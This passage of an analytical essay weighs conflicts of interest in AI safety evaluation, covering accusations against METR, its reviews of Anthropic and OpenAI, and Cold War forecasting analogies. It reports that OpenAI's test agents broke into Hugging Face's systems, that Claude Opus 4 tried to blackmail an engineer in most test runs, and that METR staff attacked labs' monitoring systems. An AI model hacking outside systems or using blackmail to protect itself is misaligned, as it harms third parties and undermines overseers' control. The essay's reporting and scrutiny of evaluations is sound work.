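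Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the way the prospect of future access influences present evaluations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator hopes to make ten more visits to a lab and expects a 90 percent chance of an invitation each time. If a harsh report would cut that chance to 60 percent, the evaluator could expect three fewer visits after writing one. An evaluator who never plans to return would lose nothing. Shutting out a well-known evaluator after a harsh report would also make the lab look bad, especially if it had publicly promised access.

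### The accusation against METR

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, and he named METR as a suitable evaluator. Two days later Kevin Bass posted his accusation, which had nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are in a non-profit vehicle.
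2. His philanthropy supports METR.
3. METR assesses Anthropic.
4. Therefore METR cannot judge Anthropic freely.

Moskovitz confirmed the first premise and said that the shares were entirely in "our foundation", with no personal benefit to him or his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Protos, Forbes had reported that the couple moved a stake into an unnamed non-profit in early 2025 and had estimated its value at $500 million that November. Forbes later put the holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent would be worth about $7.7 billion.

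Bass treated that upper limit as the actual value. He also claimed that Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, held the shares and that they made up most of its portfolio. The latest tax filing available in September showed assets of $10.1 billion and did not mention Anthropic. Even if Good Ventures holds shares worth the full $7.7 billion in addition to that $10.1 billion, they would make up only about 43 percent of the total. For them to be a majority, the foundation's other assets would have to have fallen from $10.1 billion to less than $7.7 billion since the filing.

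Little evidence supports the second premise. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, and according to the SFF recommender, METR had received no recent money from Coefficient as of late 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. That money was part of $38 million for a joint project with RAND. However, METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, so some of the couple's money could have reached METR indirectly.

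Bass could have made a better case by citing Jaan Tallinn, SFF's donor and an early investor in Anthropic. METR lists grants that SFF recommended, although it doesn't say how much it received this way. METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't cover a lab's investors. Bak-Coleman finds the same gap in AEF-1, which he says lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Nobody disputes the third premise, so the argument depends on the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose that a harsh METR review cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent and that Moskovitz's foundation held the full $7.7 billion. The foundation would lose $385 million. Suppose also that it gives away a tenth of its assets each year, spends a third of that on AI safety and gives METR a twentieth of the AI safety money. These three shares are invented, and there is no evidence that the foundation funds METR.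 On these assumptions, METR would lose about $640,000 a year, or about $13 million a year if Anthropic became worthless. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

This calculation counts only METR's own income. METR's staff may also care about other organisations that the same donors support. Bass makes this point when he writes that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did. But a collapse at Anthropic would shrink the couple's giving without ending it. TNW reports that Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from their Facebook fortune, and Good Ventures' filing lists hundreds of public stocks.

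Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. His answer is narrow, because Coefficient advises the couple on their giving whether or not it holds the shares. One commenter also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient. METR's reply rests on its conflict-of-interest policy, which states that METR has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

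The social ties between METR's staff and lab employees are a stronger objection than Moskovitz's shares because METR has disclosed the ties, though not how close they are. Gyges notes that an accountant who has lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly, an objection that a change of donors would not address.

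### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

If METR favoured Anthropic, its reviews of other labs should be harsher. OpenAI is the best comparison. METR's *Updates* lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic alone between October 2025 and November 2026, and three on OpenAI alone. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident counts as a fourth for OpenAI. The table shows six of these eleven pieces.

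| Date | Lab | METR's work | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Review of test methods for gpt-oss, its openly released models | Recommendations, with OpenAI's follow-up |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Review of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models | Evidence generally clear and reasonably complete |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | One person spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems | Several new vulnerabilities |
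| May 2026 | Anthropic | Review of a report on AI that automates research | Significant problems with the evidence |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Inquiry into the Hugging Face incident | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Two people spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems | A number of new vulnerabilities |

METR's two attacks on monitoring systems, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, are the closest match. METR did the same kind of work for the same length of time and found new weaknesses at both labs, but it tested only a subset of Anthropic's systems and brought in a second person, from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. The summaries show that METR was willing to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic, but they don't rank the weaknesses by severity, so readers can't tell from them which lab did worse.

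The October 2025 review was the most favorable to Anthropic, which had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions, so readers of the final texts can't tell how much criticism Anthropic answered and how much METR dropped.

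METR was more severe in May 2026. Anthropic had cited a survey in its argument about the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have had good reason to leave these criticisms out, or at least to make them in private.

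METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, which allows a different comparison. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR made the same statement about redactions for all four. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehaviour across all the major companies.

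None of this supports the claim that METR favours Anthropic. The evidence is weaker against the possibility that METR goes easy on every lab, because every evaluator in the comparison needs the labs' cooperation. The labs also influence what METR reviews. Anthropic may have received more reviews because it invited more, and a lab that invites reviews may expect to do well in them.

### The Hugging Face inquiry as an arrangement

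In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the events. The terms of their work are unusually well documented because OpenAI agreed in advance that METR and Redwood could describe them.

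Three people did the work at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back for two more two-day visits in August to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps they had pointed out.

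OpenAI paid the investigators no fee, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. Philanthropists supported the investigators, as METR relies on donations and Redwood had its large grant from Coefficient.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators examined came from the last week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the matters the agreement left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

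The day before the first visit, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, its central questions were what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The inquiry covered the agents' reasoning during the attack but not the earlier incidents in training, so it could only partly answer METR's questions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. It also allowed the investigators to quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and they paraphrased some of those they could not quote. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The investigators also changed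 the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

The most direct evidence of influence in METR's published work on the labs is in a footnote. METR wrote there that it depends on strong working relationships with companies. It said it knew its conduct might discourage labs from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission damages METR's claim to independence, so it is more credible than a reassurance would be. It also shows influence through access, which Bass's accusation about Anthropic stock had largely left out.

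METR's concern was not necessarily selfish. If labs stop inviting investigators, the public may learn less about later incidents, so a careful investigator with no stake in METR's future might also have softened a sentence. Readers still can't tell which sentences METR changed because of this concern.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI had editorial control. The reader praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for outside scrutiny. Another reader, replying to a separate complaint about the inquiry's narrow scope, pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the team return when the first data proved inadequate. Despite OpenAI's control over the text, the report included the central finding that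 about 700 of the company's agents had joined the attack, which made OpenAI look bad.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, drawing partly on the inquiry. The investigators had not seen the account beforehand and had no mandate to check it, so their work can't be taken as confirming it.

### Giving from AI fortunes

METR could afford to refuse a fee from OpenAI because donors were paying its staff. More of those donors may soon owe their wealth to the labs. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion in assets that could go to philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year, the total would be

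0.10 × $370 billion = $37 billion a year.

Berger gives a rounder figure of $40 billion. TNW points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's model restated by the head of the organisation that expects to benefit most from it. Both figures are projections that depend on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, since shares in private companies are hard to sell, and on people giving as much as the model assumes.

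Most of this money would go to causes other than AI. But if AI safety received only 2 percent of $37 billion, it would get $740 million a year, more than the $554 million the main philanthropic funders gave it in 2025. People and foundations whose wealth came from the labs could then provide more than half of the field's philanthropic income.

Under this formula, the budget for scrutiny would rise and fall with the labs' share prices. If the assets halved in value and donors still gave away a tenth each year, the budget would fall from $740 million to $370 million. Ransohoff notes that total giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave away a larger share. With assets of $740 billion, donors would have to give away about 13.5 percent a year to reach that total.

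TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the need for audits grew. Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. If investors had concluded that the models were less capable than they had hoped, the need for audits might shrink too. The danger is greatest if evaluators caused the fall by exposing a serious fault in a lab's models, because they would have reduced their own field's funding.

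Donors could weaken this link by selling their shares soon after a listing and investing the money elsewhere. Evaluators could refuse the money, as METR already refuses gifts from current lab employees, but that rule is harder to apply to a fund that pools many people's donations. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended philanthropic funding of guardrails by arguing that governments move more slowly and that people don't necessarily want the labs regulating themselves. That is a reason for somebody other than the labs to pay for scrutiny, but a donor whose fortune is still in lab shares is only partly independent of them.

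## Who gains when a danger is believed

An organisation has a stake in a threat if it gains money, power or standing when others believe the threat is large. A fire service has a stake in fires, because a worried city council buys more fire engines. This is no reason to criticise the service if the fires are real, but criticism would be fair if it exaggerated the danger or invented it. It would be exaggerating if it told the council to expect 400 fires when its own records suggested 200, and inventing if it reported fires that never happened.

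The service's budget grows in all three cases, so the council can't tell from the budget whether anyone misled it. It needs a later count of the fires. It also needs to know what evidence the service had when it made the forecast, because honest forecasters are sometimes badly wrong.

People who attack warnings about AI often skip this work. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) called fears that AI will kill everyone "manufactured concerns". But it also reported that METR was to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Those incidents show that some of the danger is real, though not that AI will kill anyone.

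### The bomber gap

At a Soviet air display in 1955, apparently the same ten heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this gave the impression of at least 20 aircraft, from which analysts could infer a fleet of up to 40. American intelligence then overestimated Soviet bomber production and came to believe in a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in heavy bombers.

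The Air Force gained from the mistake. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Air Force's chief of staff gave the Senate an alarming account of Soviet bomber numbers early in 1956, and the government had to speed up production of the B-52, the service's heavy bomber. But Soviet pilots had staged the display, so the Air Force did not invent this threat.

Howard Stoertz, who joined the CIA's estimating staff in 1956, recalled in a 1986 interview that the expected bombers were not appearing in Soviet units or coming out of the factories (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). The services still disagreed about them. In February 1960 the main American estimate for mid-1964 was 120 Soviet heavy bombers, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army 75.

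### Forecasts of Soviet missiles

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap". US intelligence agencies forecast Soviet missile numbers in National Intelligence Estimates, secret joint reports in which an agency that disagreed could record its own figure.

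According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies shared all their evidence. But their interests differed. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, the Army competed with it for the defence budget, and the CIA had no missile force to enlarge. Their estimates are therefore close to an experiment in which forecasters with different interests study the same evidence.

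The table shows each agency's forecast or estimate of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The majority figure for September 1961 is for that month instead.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of that range | 185 | High end of that range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | Between the CIA and the Air Force |
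| June 1961 | 50–100 | A few | At least 120 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Joined the majority | About 50 | Joined the majority |

The February figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The August figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

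The Soviet Union actually deployed its first type of ICBM at only four launchers, all at one complex, according to a 1963 estimate published by the State Department. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the same total.

The Air Force's forecasts were above the majority's, and the Army's and Navy's were at or below it, as expected from their interests. But the error they shared was much larger than their disagreement. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast was 196 launchers too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was 146 too high, about three quarters of the Air Force's error. The State Department, which also had no missiles to buy, tended to forecast too high as well.

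The Air Force was slower to give up its view. Between August 1960 and September 1961, the main forecast for mid-1963 fell from 400 launchers to between 75 and 125, a cut of about 75 percent, while the Air Force cut its forecast from 700 to about 250, or 64 percent. Its long-range forecasts were less accurate. In June 1961 it expected about 850 launchers in mid-1964, while the majority expected 200 to 400 and the Army and Navy 150 to 300. By 1963, when satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies expected 205 to 235.

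### Interest or expertise

The services may have disagreed because they knew different things about war. An interviewer asked Stoertz whether each agency had seen what it wanted to see. He said he had known some of the officers and was fairly convinced that most believed their own analysis. An officer from Strategic Air Command thought it was sensible for a big country to build a large intercontinental force, and he expected Soviet planners to think so too.

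The agencies also interpreted gaps in the evidence differently. When Soviet missile tests paused, the Air Force concluded that the missiles would soon enter service, while the CIA suspected technical trouble. Nobody could find launch sites outside the test range. The Army argued that much of this missing evidence was a sign that few missiles existed, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. The Air Force answered that the Soviet Union was huge and secretive, and later argued that a launch site could look like anything.

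This explanation is plausible, but Stoertz had some reason to prefer one in which everyone made honest mistakes. He had worked on CIA forecasts that were also badly wrong, and he wrote the 1968 paper that the CIA's account of shared evidence relies on.

The timing of the disagreement gives his account some support. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the controversy to the estimates of late 1959, and Stoertz remembered the agencies broadly agreeing before then. If that memory is right, interest alone can't explain why the Air Force broke with the others in 1959, because it had wanted missiles just as much in 1957. But Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force was already forecasting 500 missiles for 1960 in late 1957, when the CIA was forecasting 100.

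The Navy's low estimates of Soviet missile strength are harder to explain by self-interest. They gave Congress less reason to spend on Air Force missiles, which helped the Navy, but they also weakened the case for the Navy's own missile submarines, which looked more attractive if Soviet missiles could destroy bombers on the ground.

Interest and expertise may not be separate explanations, because a service built around bombers and missiles selects officers who think those weapons decide wars. The missile gap is good evidence that forecasts lean towards what the forecaster's institution needs, but poor evidence that the forecasters lied.

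### Others who gained from the missile gap

The nearest thing to an invented threat came from industry. Thomas Lanphier of General Dynamics, which made the Atlas missile, went with Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, to see CIA director Allen Dulles. They told him the Soviet Union had carried out missile tests he hadn't heard about. The CIA investigated and found no such tests. Stoertz said somebody might have mixed tests of shorter-range missiles into the figures, so even this claim could have been a mistake.

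Symington also alleged bias, but in the opposite direction. When the administration released lower forecasts, he said it had manipulated the intelligence to balance the budget. President Eisenhower did have an interest in low numbers, because they suggested that his existing missile programmes were adequate, while John F. Kennedy had an interest in high ones because he was campaigning for the presidency on the missile gap.

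The source of a threat can gain from being believed just as much as the people who warn of it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gained by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

The danger was also partly real. The evidence that led analysts to cut the ICBM estimate in September 1961 also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. Later in the decade, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By then, a reader who had learned from the missile gap to dismiss every warning would have been wrong.

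### Do warnings serve the labs?

When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the frontier labs slow down together, David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, accused them of trying to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Sacks and develops his argument. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. The argument has several steps:

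1. A warning that a model is dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful.
2. Warnings lead voters and politicians to demand rules.
3. Large labs can afford to follow the rules, and smaller rivals can't.
4. The labs that gave the warnings therefore end up with less competition.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups who benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, and the bootleggers profited because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists were sincere and didn't need to conspire with anyone. In the AI version, safety researchers are the Baptists and the labs are the bootleggers, so showing that the researchers are sincere doesn't refute the charge. But the model also doesn't imply that the researchers are wrong about the danger.

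The first step is hard to measure. A claim that a model can find security holes may attract companies that want to fix theirs. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, gives Anthropic a value of roughly $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing and treats the listing as the culmination of a campaign to spread fear and shape regulation. That value is about 55 percent above the company's valuation in May. Years of warnings clearly didn't ruin Anthropic, but its sales were also growing quickly, so the share price isn't enough to tell how much the warnings contributed.

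Warnings can also hurt the lab that issues them. The Air Force warned about Soviet missiles, and the natural response for anyone who believed it was to buy American ones, but a lab warns about its own product, which a government that believes the warning may restrict. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Townhall itself cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. And Wilcox attacks Anthropic over a test result that the company itself published, in which its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs.

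The third step depends on how lawmakers write the rules. If every AI developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, it would cost a lab with $10 billion in revenue 0.05 percent of that revenue, and a start-up with $10 million half of its revenue. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would spare the start-up. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

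The labs haven't backed the same rules either. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported it. If such laws reliably kept out rivals, OpenAI should have supported this one.

Townhall predicts that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups. It would stop a start-up that had to build a very large model to compete and couldn't afford the approval. A start-up with a smaller model would be exempt.

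A better version of the argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules because its models are open. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule that made developers control how people use their models would hurt Meta far more than Anthropic. Townhall reports that Amodei has asked for transparency and outside audits, neither of which obviously requires that kind of control. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a rule Anthropic supported that closed models could satisfy but open ones couldn't.

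Townhall also notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which would cost a company more as its products did more harm. This supports the bootlegger theory, because a company with commercial motives would support only the rules that suit it. But an omission from one essay is much weaker evidence than lobbying against liability would be.

The proposal for a joint slowdown deserves the most suspicion, because a slowdown that binds the whole industry protects the leaders' position. If it binds only the labs that agree to it, they lose ground to everyone else. But a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want everyone to slow down, so we can't infer the motive from the proposal alone. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its share of an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps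 accelerating. If so, Anthropic has a reason to seek protection, but that doesn't show that it issued its warnings for that reason.

### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have paid for campaigns both for and against safety rules.

| Group | Known donors | What it campaigns for |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic | Safeguards on AI |
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale | A single federal standard; critics say no regulation |
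| Innovation Council Action | Doesn't disclose them | The Trump administration's AI policy |

The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026. In April, when the group had disclosed $20 million from Anthropic, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. That money must have come from other donors, whom the group won't name. Anthropic's money may still have helped the election work indirectly, by covering the group's other costs and leaving more of its remaining donations for elections.

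Leading the Future discloses all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't disclose its donors. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife say they give in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so they stand to gain if people doubt the danger. Taylor Budowich, a long-time Trump adviser, leads Innovation Council Action.

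Baeza Garcia reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports safeguards. Anthropic employees have given directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic staff by the end of March, and 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI staff. About a third of the Anthropic money went to two candidates: Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass SB 53. Anthropic said its employees donate as private citizens. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI also appeared to work on safety, so the pattern may reflect the donors' beliefs about AI more than their employer's interests.

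Bores's run for Congress in New York was the clearest contest between the two sides. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent millions against him, and an affiliate of Public First Action spent money to support him. He lost. The spending shows that some of the industry's richest people thought a politician who wrote safety rules was worth stopping, though one defeat doesn't show that their money decided the race. Their opposition is hard to explain if such rules simply serve the industry, and easier to explain if OpenAI's president and Anthropic expect different rules to help them, or if they disagree about the danger.

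Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, whose employees have donated to the same candidates as Anthropic's staff. Transformer had little to gain from exposing the secrecy of Public First Action, a group on the same side, so its criticism is more believable than the same criticism from Leading the Future would be.

### Coordinated alarm and coordinated backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for a few months, announced that he had resigned because the labs were gambling with people's lives. Within weeks several publications claimed that funders of AI safety had organised the alarm that followed. The Stanford Review, a student publication, called it a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge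 about the groups issuing warnings.

Some of the evidence concerns funding. Encode AI, an advocacy group that helped organise the employees' letter of July 2026, receives funds from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coxon received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at newsrooms including the Guardian and Fast Company and offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more.

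Other evidence concerns publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his announcement. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Three people, including Encode AI's general counsel, shared the post within 15 minutes. Wilcox says a communications firm, DEY, had been seeking interviews for Coxon.

This is good evidence that someone planned the publicity for Coxon's resignation, but not that a funder ordered it or that he didn't mean what he said, since sincere people also hire publicists. To show that a funder was behind it, a critic would need to find out who paid DEY or produce messages between the funders and Coxon.

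The wider theory also has to explain the event that set off the alarm, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which no safety group caused. Campaigners may have exploited the attack, as the Stanford Review says, but responding quickly to an unexpected event is different from planning a crisis.

Shared funding is weak evidence of coordination in a field with so few funders. Suppose 70 percent of AI safety organisations take money from the same donor (an invented figure). If a critic picked four organisations at random, the chance that at least two took that donor's money would be 1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or about 92 percent. The critic would nearly always find a connection, whether or not the organisations had ever spoken to each other.

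Townhall also reports that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that shared Coxon's post were foreign. That figure is meaningless without the share of all X accounts that are foreign, and most of the site's users live outside the United States.

The journalism fellowships raise a more serious question, because a donor who pays for reporting on AI can increase the attention the subject gets. Comparing the fellows' articles on AI with those by other reporters at the same newspapers could show whether the funding also influences the content. The critics have shown who pays for the fellowships but haven't made that comparison.

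The Stanford Review's article includes no comment from the people it accuses, though it concedes that their recommendations might reduce the risk from AI. Anthropic's reply about its employees' donations doesn't address the claim of a campaign. METR's defence of its funding addresses its own independence, not Coxon's publicity.

Someone could use the critics' own methods to accuse them of a coordinated backlash paid for by opponents of regulation. Kevin Bass posted his accusation against METR on 14 September, The Blaze's article appeared on the 16th, Crozier's on the 17th and Townhall's on the 18th. They repeated many of the same names and connections. Sacks and Lonsdale both edited the Stanford Review as students, and Lonsdale now helps to fund Leading the Future. But a simpler explanation is that Amodei published his essay on 12 September and people who already distrusted him responded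 to it. The dates and connections don't show that Leading the Future paid for any of the articles, just as Encode AI's grants don't show that Tallinn planned Coxon's resignation.

The table lists what each party could gain if people believe in the danger and what it could gain if they don't, whether or not the party ever acted on that interest.

| Party | Gain if people believe in the danger | Gain if people doubt it |
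|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Money for bombers and missiles | Little |
| US Army | Little | Less money for a rival service |
| US Navy | A stronger case for missile submarines | Less money for a rival service |
| Eisenhower's administration | Little | Support for its existing budget |
| Kennedy's campaign | An issue to run on | Little |
| Khrushchev | Fear of Soviet power | A weaker American build-up |
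| Labs that sell closed models | Publicity, and possibly rules that burden rivals | Fewer restrictions and less public backlash |
| Developers of open-weight models | Little | Freedom to release their models |
| Investors in AI start-ups | Little | Lower costs and fewer delays |
| AI safety researchers and evaluators | Grants, jobs and influence | Little |
| Critics concerned with AI's present harms | Little | More attention to bias, misinformation and privacy |

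## Rival armed services and rival AI companies

If an organisation's advice depends on what it has to sell, organisations with different products should give different advice about the same danger, and each should change its advice when its products change. Between 1957 and 1961, the American armed services gave conflicting advice about which forces would deter the Soviet Union.

### The dispute over Polaris

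The Navy was developing the Polaris submarine missile and argued for finite deterrence, a strategy that relies on a small, hard-to-destroy force able to devastate the enemy's cities. The Air Force, which had bombers and was building land-based missiles, argued for counterforce, which targets the enemy's weapons and bases and so needs a large, accurate force.

The Army argued for more conventional ground troops. General Maxwell Taylor, its chief of staff from 1955, thought "a few hundred reliable and accurate missiles" and a shrinking bomber fleet would be enough for nuclear retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005) portrays him as disgruntled about the Army's share of the defence budget. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it isn't a neutral source on the dispute.

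The two nuclear strategies had very different effects on spending, because the Air Force's requirement under counterforce could keep growing with the Soviet force, while the Navy's under finite deterrence had a natural limit. If the Soviet Union built 100 more missile silos and the United States needed two warheads to destroy each one, counterforce would require 200 more American warheads. Finite deterrence would require none, as long as the submarines could still survive an attack and reach the same cities.

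Burr (2009), in *A Moment in Cold War History*, collected declassified papers in which naval officers worked out that limit. A planning group under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson reported in December 1957 that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. By that estimate, each of the first ten weapons would cause on average three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety (0.25/10 against 0.75/90), so a country gains less and less by adding weapons.

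Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, considered about 40 submarines with 16 missiles each a reasonable force. Because the Soviet Union couldn't find them, a president would have time to think before retaliating, and Soviet leaders would gain little by striking first. Burke also claimed that finite deterrence would kill fewer people than counterforce if war came. Counterforce relied on large weapons exploding at ground level, which spread more fallout.

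In early 1960 officials told Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". Stans asked why the country then needed its other missiles, its bombers and its overseas bases. He said he was told that this was "someone else's problem". A budget director has reasons to want fewer weapons, but his question was a good one, and the reply suggests that the people promoting each weapon didn't think they had to justify the whole force.

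The Navy's papers also show its institutional interest. In 1957 Admiral Ruthven Libby wrote that missile submarines could largely "supplant" Strategic Air Command, and that the country should spend money on them rather than on more B-52 bombers. In January 1961 Rear Admiral George Miller proposed moving nuclear striking forces from the United States to mobile bases at sea. Two more senior officers agreed with much of his paper but warned that others would see it as "parochial", because his plan would let the Navy do the job alone.

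People with no stake in the Navy's submarines reached similar conclusions, which is better evidence for the Navy's case. Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recommended in January 1959 that the United States threaten a "finite" list of Soviet control centres and power bases with forces that were hard to find. He wanted to spend the savings on conventional forces. President Kennedy's science advisers also supported finite deterrence.

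Harvey Sapolsky writes in *Getting MAD*, edited by Sokolski (2004), that much of the Navy dreaded Polaris because officers feared that missiles would take money from conventional ships. Finite deterrence helped to reassure them because it needed only a limited number of submarines. The strategy therefore suited the Navy partly because it promised to keep the new programme small, which isn't what a critic would expect from a service trying to sell as many missiles as possible.

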